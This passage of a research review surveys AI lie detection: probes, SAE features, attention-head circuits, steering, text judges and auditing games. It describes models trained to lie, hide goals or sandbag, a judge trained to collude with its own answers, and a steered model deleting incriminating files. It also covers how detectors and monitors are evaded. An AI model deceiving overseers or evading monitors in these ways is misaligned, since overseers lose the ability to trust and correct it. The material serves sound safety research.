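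| Setting | Probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender-Secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The comparison isn't exact, because the probes in the last column read activations from a follow-up question about deception. But the gap is large, and a developer who wants to catch an unfamiliar kind of lie faces the conditions in the middle column.

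The labels also contain errors. The two harm-pressure settings use questions from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Cooney had a model without refusal training check these questions, and it marked the official answers to about 30% as questionable. Among the harm-pressure choice responses in Llama 3.3 70B's labels, it disagreed with the official answer for 34% of those labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. The checking model may be wrong too, but some of the "lies" are probably correct answers, and a detector is wrongly penalized for not flagging them.

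### New kinds of lies

Al Zami and colleagues measured the same problem on Llama 3.3 70B by training a probe on one dataset at a time and testing it on all the others. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the probe's own dataset and 0.732 on the rest. In 6 of the 30 transfers, the probe did worse than chance.

One suspected cause was that many probes learn from text the model did not write. Anthropic tested this by getting open models to lie in 12 settings, then fine-tuning the same models to answer whether they had lied. Training on half the types of lie raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, but the AUROC on the others reached only about 0.70 to 0.75. So training on a model's own lies isn't enough to make a detector work as well on other types of lie. Asking a larger model that had no special training often worked better than using the fine-tuned detectors.

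More varied training data may help, but the evidence conflicts. In Al Zami and colleagues' tests on Llama, a probe trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the one left out, well above the 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. Moustafa and colleagues found that training on a mix of fabrication, omission and exaggeration never gave the best result. They drew all three kinds of example from the same dataset, so the mix may have been less varied than it sounds.

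Al Zami and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labelled lies. They had each model play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracted the average activation for the honest characters from the average for the deceptive ones. On Llama, the resulting direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 across datasets. It also transferred better than the single-dataset probes on Mistral and Gemma, but did worse than them on Qwen, where it scored 0.453 against their 0.559. Qwen often broke character, but the direction still failed after the researchers had largely fixed that, and they don't know why.

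Even detectors with good average scores perform less well at a strict threshold. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each setting, and the best detector on any model caught 47% of the lies. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, under 5% of the answers flagged by such a detector would be lies.

### What else a lie probe responds to

Moustafa and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 for nearly all their probes on the knowledge-report lies. Random errors would leave the scores near 0.5, so the probes must be responding strongly to something. The team suggests that a model represents a fabricated fact and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways.

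Al Zami and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation. Of Llama's 139 lies in this setting, 125 are denials of knowledge, but only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers are. A detector that only checked whether the reply denies knowledge, without using the activations, would get an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that happened to give low scores to denials would do far worse than chance, even if the model represented all lies in the same way.

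To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest answers. The role-play directions now scored between 0.71 and 0.72. This is weak evidence of success, because 2.5% of 1,000 random directions scored above 0.733 on the same replies.

They then built a direction for whether the model knows the answer. They used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details of real places, and inserted the same denial as the reply to every question. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave a direction that scored 0.793 on the identical replies. A similar direction worked on Mistral and, by a narrow margin, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies.

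This is better evidence that a probe can detect whether the model knows the answer. But the lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions, so the direction may partly distinguish types of question.

The same experiments show how a false alarm rate can mislead. One role-play direction, built from characters who deny what they know, caught 88% of the knowledge-report lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. At the same threshold, it flagged 95% of the honest denials, although a developer who had checked it only on ordinary instructions would expect about 1%.

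von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for other things that probes confuse with lying. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, each of which answered as a helpful assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant, even if it fits the character. Someone who thinks a character's sincere beliefs can't be lies may not want these answers flagged at all.

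In the ordinary version of the test, the system prompt gives the answer away, since all the false statements come from characters. The researchers therefore also put both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt. They added three tests that separate truth from something that often accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model becomes more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
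- **Persona belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt doesn't say whether that person would state it.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one follows the instruction, "[11]".

The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B show how much depends on the training data:

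| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
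| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same statements, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The compliance results are the clearest because they don't depend on how anyone defines a character's beliefs. "(13)" is no worse a lie than "[11]", but every probe in the first five rows tends to rank it as worse. Developers train models to be honest, so a lie usually also breaks an instruction, and a probe can learn to detect the disobedience.

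The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added training questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so that obeying the prompt no longer always meant telling the truth. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove those confusions. The 0.976 on characters is more impressive because the training data contained no such characters. The probe also stayed above 0.9 in both persona tests on the two other models.

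Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the special tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so something else must have caused the low score. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions and answers, but a model in ordinary use may drift into a character over a long conversation.

Another way to test specificity is to use a statement that is a lie in one situation and true in another. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this with a model that has a hidden goal when it serves enterprise customers but not when it serves free users. A probe separated the model's false denials to enterprise customers from its honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. For free users, the same kind of denial is true, and the AUROC was 0.745. A detector that responded only to lying would have scored about 0.5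 on these true denials, so the probe was probably also responding to the topic of the goal, though most of its signal seems related to lying.

### Models trained to lie

A model that lies because its prompt tells it to may differ from one that learned to lie in training. Cooney compared the two, using his 13 models with hidden beliefs for the trained lies. For the prompted lies, he combined trivia questions with 128 system prompts, half encouraging honesty and half encouraging lying.

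He tested the same kind of probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, and a new one that reads the activation when the model answers "Did you lie in the last message?" Another detector asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the conversation and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of its replies. These are the median results:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted | Balanced accuracy: trained | AUROC: prompted | AUROC: trained |
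|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On the trained liars, the first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold had become almost useless. Someone with labelled examples could choose a better threshold, but a developer looking for an unknown lie has no such examples.

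Cooney tested whether the training caused these failures by instructing an untrained model to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe worked well on this model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training the behaviour into the model probably made the probe less accurate. The other probe and the unrelated questions were near chance even on the untrained model, so they seem unable to recognise this kind of lie at all.

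The fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, read each model's written reasoning and answer and judged whether the model had lied. Its balanced accuracy was still 0.82 on the trained liars, though it had the advantage of reading the same reasoning that Cooney had used to confirm what those models believed.

*Telling FIBS* reports more encouraging results for probes. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC for detecting false denials was 0.91 for a probe and 0.94 for an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The models' self-reports also reached 0.91, so the probe added little on the typical model. Results varied a lot between models. On one that deliberately does badly at maths, four kinds of probe scored only 0.60 to 0.64.

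In 2025, Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic compared prompting, fine-tuning and probes on a range of dishonest models. They treat honesty and lie detection as closely related problems, because a model made more honest could classify the original model's lies. Cooney reports that probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku in that study, which raised the worry that they might fail on more capable models.

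Cooney's own results suggest otherwise, at least for prompted lies. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. It's unclear whether this holds for trained lies, since all the models trained to lie came from two closely related models with 27 billion parameters.

How accurate a lie detector needs to be depends on what a developer wants to claim. Cooney distinguishes a weak hope, that detectors can provide useful clues in an audit, from a strong hope, that they can justify statements such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with 95% probability". He thinks the weak hope is plausible and the strong one is far from achievable. On prompted lies by GLM 5.1, a capable open model, the best detector apart from the judge reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91,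 despite heavy tuning.

### Reading internals or reading text

Cooney's figures for individual models show when each approach is better. He hid the system prompt from the judge, so it couldn't see the instruction to lie.

| Model | Probe on honest and dishonest instructions | Judge that reads the text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.84 | 0.95 |
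| GLM 5.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 don't write out their reasoning before they answer. A judge that sees only a wrong answer to a trivia question has little evidence of whether the model lied or made a mistake, but a probe can still read the activations. The other two models do write out their reasoning, and it often reveals the lie. Cooney didn't ask any model to keep signs of lying out of its reasoning, so a judge may do worse on a model that tries to. Judges can also do well without written reasoning when the conversation contains the evidence, which may be why the judge did best overall on Liars' Bench.

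*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, makes a more general case for reading internals. A model used as a judge has to be capable and trustworthy, and a developer may not have one that is both. The team trained one model to judge safety accurately except when it saw its own answers about bioweapons, which it always declared safe. The team also trained another to write poor code along with an argument that persuaded a weaker judge to accept the code. A linear probe can't collude with the model it monitors, and a persuasive argument can affect the probe's output only by changing the model's activations.

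These examples show that such failures are possible, but the team built them for that purpose, so they give little evidence of how often the failures happen. The team also accepts that a judge may handle unfamiliar lies better than a probe, because a judge can draw on broad knowledge of the world, while a probe is limited to what it learned from its training examples. This is consistent with the poor transfer of probes on Liars' Bench.

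Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest*, a competition in summer 2026, tested detectors of both kinds. In its call for proposals, Cadenza Labs asked how much researchers can learn from weights and activations beyond what they can learn from the text alone. EleutherAI's researchers competed against 18 other teams for four weeks and tried hundreds of detectors on models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, according to their *aletheia retrospective*.

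The winner of the track that allowed access to internals had the suspect model judge its own transcript, and scored that judgement. Al Zami and colleagues tested their own detectors on eight of the ten final datasets. They estimate that an ordinary probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions would have come 5th among the 30 published entries, with an average AUROC of 0.784, and that their role-play direction would have come 11th, with 0.705. Including the tokens of the models' written reasoning raised the role-play direction's score to 0.799, enough for 3rd. So written reasoning can help both detectors that read activations and detectors that read text.

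Some detectors already combine questioning a model with reading its activations. The "Did you lie?" probe reads the activation at the model's reply to a question. It was slightly worse than the ordinary probe on lies that models were prompted to tell but clearly better on lies they were trained to tell, which suggests that questioning a model can bring out information a probe would otherwise miss. Adding two probes together has given less consistent results. When Al Zami and colleagues added their knowledge direction to the role-play direction, the average AUROC across datasets barely changed on Llama, rose by 0.032 on Mistral and fell by 0.061 on Gemma.

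FAR.AI's team recommends running probes alongside text judges, since a probe takes very little compute and may catch lies that a judge misses. They don't report testing the combination. Suppose a probe and a judge each catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 1% of honest answers, and a developer acts only when both raise an alarm. If their mistakes were independent, 100,000 answers with 100 lies would produce 81 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so 89% of alarms would be correct, compared with 8% for either detector alone.

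The two detectors' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. Both could wrongly flag an honest answer about a dangerous subject, or a story in which a character lies. A developer would have to measure how often both wrongly flag the same answer before relying on the combination.

A developer might also want to use a lie detector during training, but FAR.AI reports in *The Deception Problem* that training a model against one can teach the model to evade the detector instead of being honest.

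## What does lie detection take from the wider field, and what does it give back?

Researchers built most lie detectors from parts that others in interpretability had developed for different purposes. A part can be a tool, such as a procedure for training a linear probe, an assumption about networks that makes the tool worth trying, such as the idea that models represent features as directions, or an explanation of why a detector works or fails. The distinction matters because a tool can work well even if the assumption behind it is wrong, and a detector that nobody can explain may fail in situations nobody has tested.

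### Probes and the assumption behind them

Lie detection took its main tool, almost unchanged, from probing. Researchers who test models for lies follow the same steps as the linguists who tested models for grammar.

Lie detection borrowed the linear representation hypothesis along with the probe, but the hypothesis does not guarantee that a probe trained on one kind of lie will detect another, as a lie detector must. Suppose a model represents invented facts along the direction (1, 0) and false denials of knowledge along (0, 1). Both kinds of lie have a direction, so the hypothesis holds. But a probe trained on invented facts has the weights (1, 0), so the part of an activation that marks a false denial adds nothing to its score.

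A general lie detector also needs something that is the same inside the model whenever it lies. Smith and colleagues point out that any lie detection method needs a common signal, including interrogation, which works, to the extent that it does, because liars tend to be more stressed, though people can lie without being stressed. In a model, the signal could help produce the lie or be a by-product, such as a feature that responds to false statements whoever makes them. Smith and colleagues expect by default that simple, reflex-like kinds of deception each have their own mechanism. The poor transfer of probes on Liars' Bench fits that expectation, though wrong labels and shortcuts in the training data could also cause it.

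### Features labelled "deception"

Feature dictionaries seem to offer a ready-made lie detector, since many contain features with labels such as "deception and betrayal". *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these features are active when a model lies, using a scenario adapted from the party game Secret Hitler. The model reads a transcript of an invented game in which it secretly leads one faction and the other players demand to know which side it is on. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

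In Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, most of the expected features stayed inactive during these lies, including those labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. The team also turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B to stop it from lying, but none of these changes worked. Similar changes to a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering method itself could work.

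The study ran only 2 to 30 trials per model. The model was also playing a game, so even a feature that tracked real deception might not respond. But the labels are suspect too, since a feature that responds to stories about betrayal can get the label "deception" even if it plays no role in lying.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found a similar confusion with reasoning. They selected features that seemed to respond to written reasoning, then inserted a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. Researchers could run the same test on deception features by putting words like "betrayal" into honest messages.

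DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about an insider tip and compared feature activity between responses that made the trade and responses that refused. The two groups separated clearly, and the team suggests that the dictionary captures ethical decision-making. But the features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". A response that makes a trade contains more about trading, so the groups may differ only in topic. Making a forbidden trade isn't a lie either, since the trader lies only if it later hides the tip from its boss. The dictionary was more useful here for explaining the separation than for detecting lies, because its features offer clues to how the two groups differ.

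SAE dictionaries haven't clearly improved probes. Moustafa and colleagues trained deception probes on Gemma-2-27B's ordinary activations and on SAE features from the same layer. The SAE probes generally scored the same or slightly worse, except on harm pressure, where some scores improved, perhaps because the features helped separate deception from other safety-related signals.

### The heads behind a false answer

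Circuit analysis has contributed more explanations. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told LLaMA-2-70b-chat either to be honest or to lie, then asked it whether simple statements were true. They trained truth probes on the activations from one condition and tested them on the other. In the early and middle layers, many probes transferred well, with accuracies of up to 90%. After about layer 23, accuracy for many probes fell far below chance, to as low as 10%, and the directions the probes learned in the two conditions were nearly opposite. This could mean that, when told to lie, the model first computes whether the statement is true and then reverses the result.

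If so, a truth probe can be accurate when a model is honest and almost always wrong when the model lies. The finding also suggests that developers should read what the model represents as true before the reversal. A detector could compare readings from before and after the reversal and flag any disagreement, though Campbell and colleagues didn't build such a detector.

They then patched the outputs of attention heads from the honest run into the lying run. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. A search on 50 examples narrowed the set to 46 heads, under 1% of the total. Patching only those heads gave 83% correct answers on statements about science. On five other topics, the share was between 40% and 72%, compared with 65% to 98% for the honest model.

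A model can also override a correct answer without being told to lie. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi and colleagues gave models prompts containing examples with wrong labels. A few heads in the later layers attended to those labels and made the model more likely to repeat them. Removing the heads reduced the copying.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, traced a lie through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chat format puts a few tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. When the prompt told the model to lie about the capital of Australia, the logit lens showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at these tokens, before the model had written anything. The tokens attended to the subject of the question around layer 10 and to words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. The last token before the reply then picked up the result around layer 13. Blocking these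 steps made the model worse at lying. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the rate at which the model makes honest mistakes.

Part of this circuit seems only to read the instruction. Blocking attention to the word "lie" would stop the lie even if that route had nothing else to do with lying, because the model couldn't use the word to determine its answer. A model that learned in training to hide a belief has no such word in its prompt, so these heads may play no part in its lies.

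Sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistake, needs no such instruction. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied it in 12 open models by ranking each model's attention heads in two ways. One ranking measured how much a head's output differed between users with right and wrong opinions, and the other measured how much it differed between true and false statements. The study then compared the top $\sqrt{N}$ or so heads from each ranking, where $N$ is the number of heads in the model. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so each list had 15. The two lists shared 13 heads, compared with about $15^2/208 \approx 1$ expected by chance. Across the models, the lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads.

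Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging statements, which went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that sycophantic models register the user's error and agree anyway. The result suggests that these heads help the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user. But if they carried the model's only signal that a statement is false, silencing them should also have lowered that accuracy, so the model probably has another way to detect false statements.

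The study calls the contrast between true and false statements "factual lying", although it doesn't require the model to lie. When Pandey used explicit instructions to lie instead, the overlap with sycophancy was smaller in most of the seven models tested, and in Gemma-2-2B it fell to 6 of 15 heads.

None of these four circuit studies shows that choosing the right heads makes a detector more accurate than an ordinary probe. Probes trained on sycophancy detected "factual lying" with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on three models and 0.61 on a fourth. Pandey estimates that a usable monitor would need an AUROC of roughly 0.9 and few false alarms, and offers the shared signal as a research aid instead.

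The circuit helps explain why a probe might keep working after a developer trains a model to behave better. Llama 3.3 70B has the same base weights as Llama 3.1 70B but newer post-training, and its rate of sycophantic agreement was 3.5%, compared with 39% for Llama 3.1. The overlap between the two rankings hardly changed, from 57 of 72 heads to 51. Pandey also trained Mistral-7B against sycophancy, which reduced the rate from 28% to 2%, but the signal remained readable, and the transfer of probes from sycophancy to lying changed by less than 0.03.

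### Steering a model towards honesty

If a direction in a model's activations controls lying, a developer could use it to prevent lies as well as detect them. Huan and colleagues recorded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations on 200 pairs of prompts, one asking for the truth and the other for a lie. They found the main direction in which the pairs differed, then steered along it in layers 10 to 15. When the model was told to lie, steering toward honesty raised its share of honest answers from 20% to 60%. Steering the other way reduced it to zero. Steering toward honesty only slightly reduced general ability, with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, falling from 61.3% to 59.7%.

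A model that tells the truth when told to lie has also disobeyed. The direction might therefore make the model less obedient rather than more honest, the same confusion von Klinski and colleagues found in lie probes.

A second experiment partly avoids this problem. A model played a salesperson over three rounds of conversation and had a reason to mislead the buyer, but was not told to do so. Steering it towards honesty reduced sales, but steered agents generally sold more than equally honest agents whose honesty depended only on the prompt.

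For lie detection, steering is mainly a way to check what a probe has found. If adding the probe's direction makes a model more honest in settings where honesty and obedience differ, the direction is probably involved in lying. But this check doesn't measure how well the probe detects lies, and AxBench found that a direction can detect a concept well but be poor at steering.

### What the field gets in return

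Lie detection gives interpretability a way to test plausible explanations. Checking one feature during actual lies cast doubt on its label, "deception and betrayal", which had looked reasonable. Researchers can also compare detectors that read activations with models that read only the text, to see whether examining the internals adds anything.

The value of such a test depends on how realistic it is. About 25 researchers discussed this at a February 2026 meeting, which FAR.AI describes in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026). Their favourite proposal was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task without triggering a second team's monitor. The second team may interrogate the model. Because the first team chose the task, everyone can learn afterwards whether the monitor missed it. The group gave low ratings to simple transcripts of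 models lying on instruction, which it considered too easy or too unlike realistic deception. Most of the circuit and steering experiments on lying use that kind of example.

Researchers can also use lies to test whether findings hold under new conditions. Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions transferred well between topics for plain statements, but Campbell and colleagues found that the directions reversed when the model was told to lie.

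Pandey also found that, for opinions on contested questions, the models used many of the same heads as for factual errors, but the direction for agreement was almost perpendicular to the one for factual correctness. (The cosine between them was below 0.14 in size, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.) A probe for one would therefore probably not work on the other, despite the shared heads. FAR.AI's workshop report lists evidence on transfer among the things any serious paper on deception detection should provide, and 12 of 15 voters called it essential.

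Researchers who study lie detection also have to decide what it means for a model to believe something, a question they can often ignore when they study grammar or arithmetic. Smith and colleagues explain the difficulty with a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions, where an observer who knows two can often infer the third. Animals want food and safety, so their actions reveal a lot about what they believe. Researchers are much less sure what a language model wants, if anything, so they can't easily tell a lie from a mistake by watching what it does.

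Interpretability's role in lie detection is to find internal evidence that distinguishes lying from ignorance when a model's behaviour fits both. Pandey attempts this in a study of sycophancy, since agreeing with a wrong user could come from ignorance or from giving in. Pandey uses "lying" to mean only that a signal in the activations separates true statements from false ones, and makes no claim about intent.

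### Can only internal methods expose a capable deceiver?

Smith and colleagues note that many researchers argue only interpretability can detect strategic deception, because a sufficiently capable schemer would behave almost exactly like an honest model. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's deception team gives a reason to expect that examining a model's internals would help. A model can learn to answer "No" to "Are you misaligned?" by reflex. But to deceive only when nobody will notice, or to invent consistent excuses, it probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth. Researchers should then be able to find traces of these representations in its activations.

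To show how questioning can fail, the team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having this goal unless given a password. It denied the goal convincingly. But anyone who compared its physics answers with its answers on other subjects could notice the word, so the example shows a limit of interrogation, not of all behavioural tests.

Two other cases the team cites are harder to dismiss. In an exercise by Anthropic, the group that could see only a model's outputs failed to discover its hidden misbehaviour. In a study of models that deliberately underperformed, the testers couldn't identify those models from outputs alone. But these failures don't prove that a probe would have worked.

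The main reply is that internal methods need labelled examples just as other methods do. A developer usually trains a probe on known examples of deception, and has to check any detector against such examples before trusting it. If people can't recognise a schemer's lies from its behaviour, they can't supply examples of them. The developer can train the probe on lies that people do recognise and hope that it also detects the rest, but can't test whether it does.

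Deception might also leave no consistent trace. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, where one piece moves aside so that another can attack. An opponent can learn to expect this, but the program may have no component that represents discovered attacks, because each one results from a separate search through possible moves. Smith and colleagues don't think today's language models work quite like this, but a model that did long chains of reasoning in its activations might be somewhat similar.

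Internal methods may still have an advantage during training. FAR.AI's team argues that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly puts pressure on a model's outputs, so the model may learn to pass a judge that reads its text before it learns to evade a probe. The model also can't easily suppress its existing representations, because its other abilities depend on them. The team reports little sign of evasion in its own reinforcement learning experiments, though deliberately training a model to pass a probe can teach it to evade the probe.

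On this evidence, developers have good reason to read a model's activations as well as its text. But the claim that only internal methods could work is strongest when a deceptive model's behaviour shows no sign of deception, which is also when developers would find it hardest to check a probe.

### Does a detector need a known mechanism?

Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis is most necessary when a developer wants to show that a model lacks a capability or to guarantee its safety on untested inputs. A high AUROC supports neither claim. A developer who knew that a probe tracked obedience instead of truth could predict that it would fail on an honest answer that breaks an instruction. The reversal that Campbell and colleagues found is useful for the same reason, since it can be used to predict the layers at which a truth probe will give misleading results.

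But researchers can find such weaknesses without knowing the mechanism behind them. Von Klinski and colleagues found and corrected the confusion with obedience using only new test cases and training examples, without knowing which attention heads were responsible.

Knowing a mechanism can also give researchers false confidence. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may correctly identify one route to a behaviour but miss others. In Pandey's 70-billion-parameter models, for example, silencing the shared heads no longer showed that they were necessary, probably because other components could do the same job. An alarm based only on those heads might miss a lie produced by other components. Researchers could also spend the time this analysis takes on testing the detector with more kinds of lie.

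The researchers at FAR.AI's workshop seem to have accepted this trade-off. According to the workshop report, they considered it essential to establish whether a model is really lying and to specify what a detector should detect. They thought documenting what the detector actually measures was extremely useful, but too difficult to require of every paper.

That order makes sense for a detector used to decide where an auditor should look, because the auditor can investigate each alarm. It is less reassuring if a developer treats the absence of an alarm as evidence of honesty. No set of tests covers every way of lying, so it would help to understand how the detector works. But the mechanisms found so far come mostly from models prompted to give wrong answers.

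## Do other narrow agendas depend on the field in the same way?

Lie detection relies mainly on one borrowed tool, the linear probe. Researchers working on other safety problems have borrowed different tools, and in one well-known case they didn't need to borrow any.

### Evaluation awareness

Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic had to work out how much of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising safety tests. One test had 100 invented scenarios in which the model works on its own and has a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. In one, it can delete evidence of its own misconduct just before a compliance scan. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, the model misbehaved in none of the scenarios, but in over 80% of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

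The simplest remedy is to discard responses that mention a test and score the rest. That works only if the model always mentions its suspicion that it is being tested, so Anthropic tried to suppress the suspicion itself.

The team first needed directions that might represent it. They trained an SAE on a copy of the model saved partway through its later training, then used it to compare an early copy with the final one. Four of the features whose activity grew most on the misalignment tests responded respectively to fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. The team used these four and found six more SAE features by less systematic searching. They made another four directions by subtracting one activation from another. One was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of "The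 following is a real scenario".

They then steered the model away from each direction at every token. In all 14 interventions, the model mentioned testing less often. Several also made it misbehave. The highest rates were 8 to 9% of the scenarios, but most interventions gave a rate between 1 and 5% or had no such effect. As a control, the team steered along ten random SAE features of the same length. This reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misbehaviour, so the results don't just come from disturbing the model.

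The control is weaker for the four subtraction vectors because Anthropic gave all its SAE features a standard length but let the vectors' lengths vary, which also makes it hard to compare the two kinds fairly. Both kinds had some success. When another model ran longer, multi-turn audits, the feature for fake content and the vector for fictional scenarios each increased more than one kind of bad behaviour. The SAE features had no clear advantage over vectors that anyone with access to the activations can make from two sentences. The dictionary was more useful at the start, when it helped the team notice fake and fictional content without having to guess what to look for.

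The 8% figure doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. Steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario the steered model deleted the incriminating files without reasoning about the decision, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves. A direction might also represent both recognition of tests and ethical restraint, so suppressing one would suppress the other. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it less likely, because the sentences used to make the subtraction vectors don't mention good or bad conduct.

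The effect also depended on the test. In scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases in 50. In scenarios about financial crime it stayed at zero. Even when steered, the new model did no worse than the previous one, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the original 100 scenarios and over 40% of the research ones. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains only part of the improvement between the two models.

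The team also checked whether the four growing features mattered when nobody was steering the model. They took 1,000 responses from an earlier copy of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so most of the variation must have other causes.

### Hidden objectives

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a secret goal, and other groups try to discover it. In the best-known example, from 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scores its answers, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. The fourth team, mentioned earlier, could see only the model's outputs.

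That suggests access matters, though one losing team is weak evidence. Better access also doesn't have to involve reading activations. Marks and colleagues introduced a technique that gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The technique doesn't work in an ordinary chat window, but it requires no knowledge of the model's internals. A model that has learned to hide something as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user.

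People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to audit. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of teaching the model not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right.

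| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus completing raw text with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing how the model's reply begins | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. They succeed because a helper model writes many varied prompts and runs them all. When the agent had to operate the same techniques itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it rarely used them well. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

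Tools that use model internals (two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles) raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference when the model had learned from example conversations instead. With the stronger training against confession, they reduced success by 3 to 4 percentage points.

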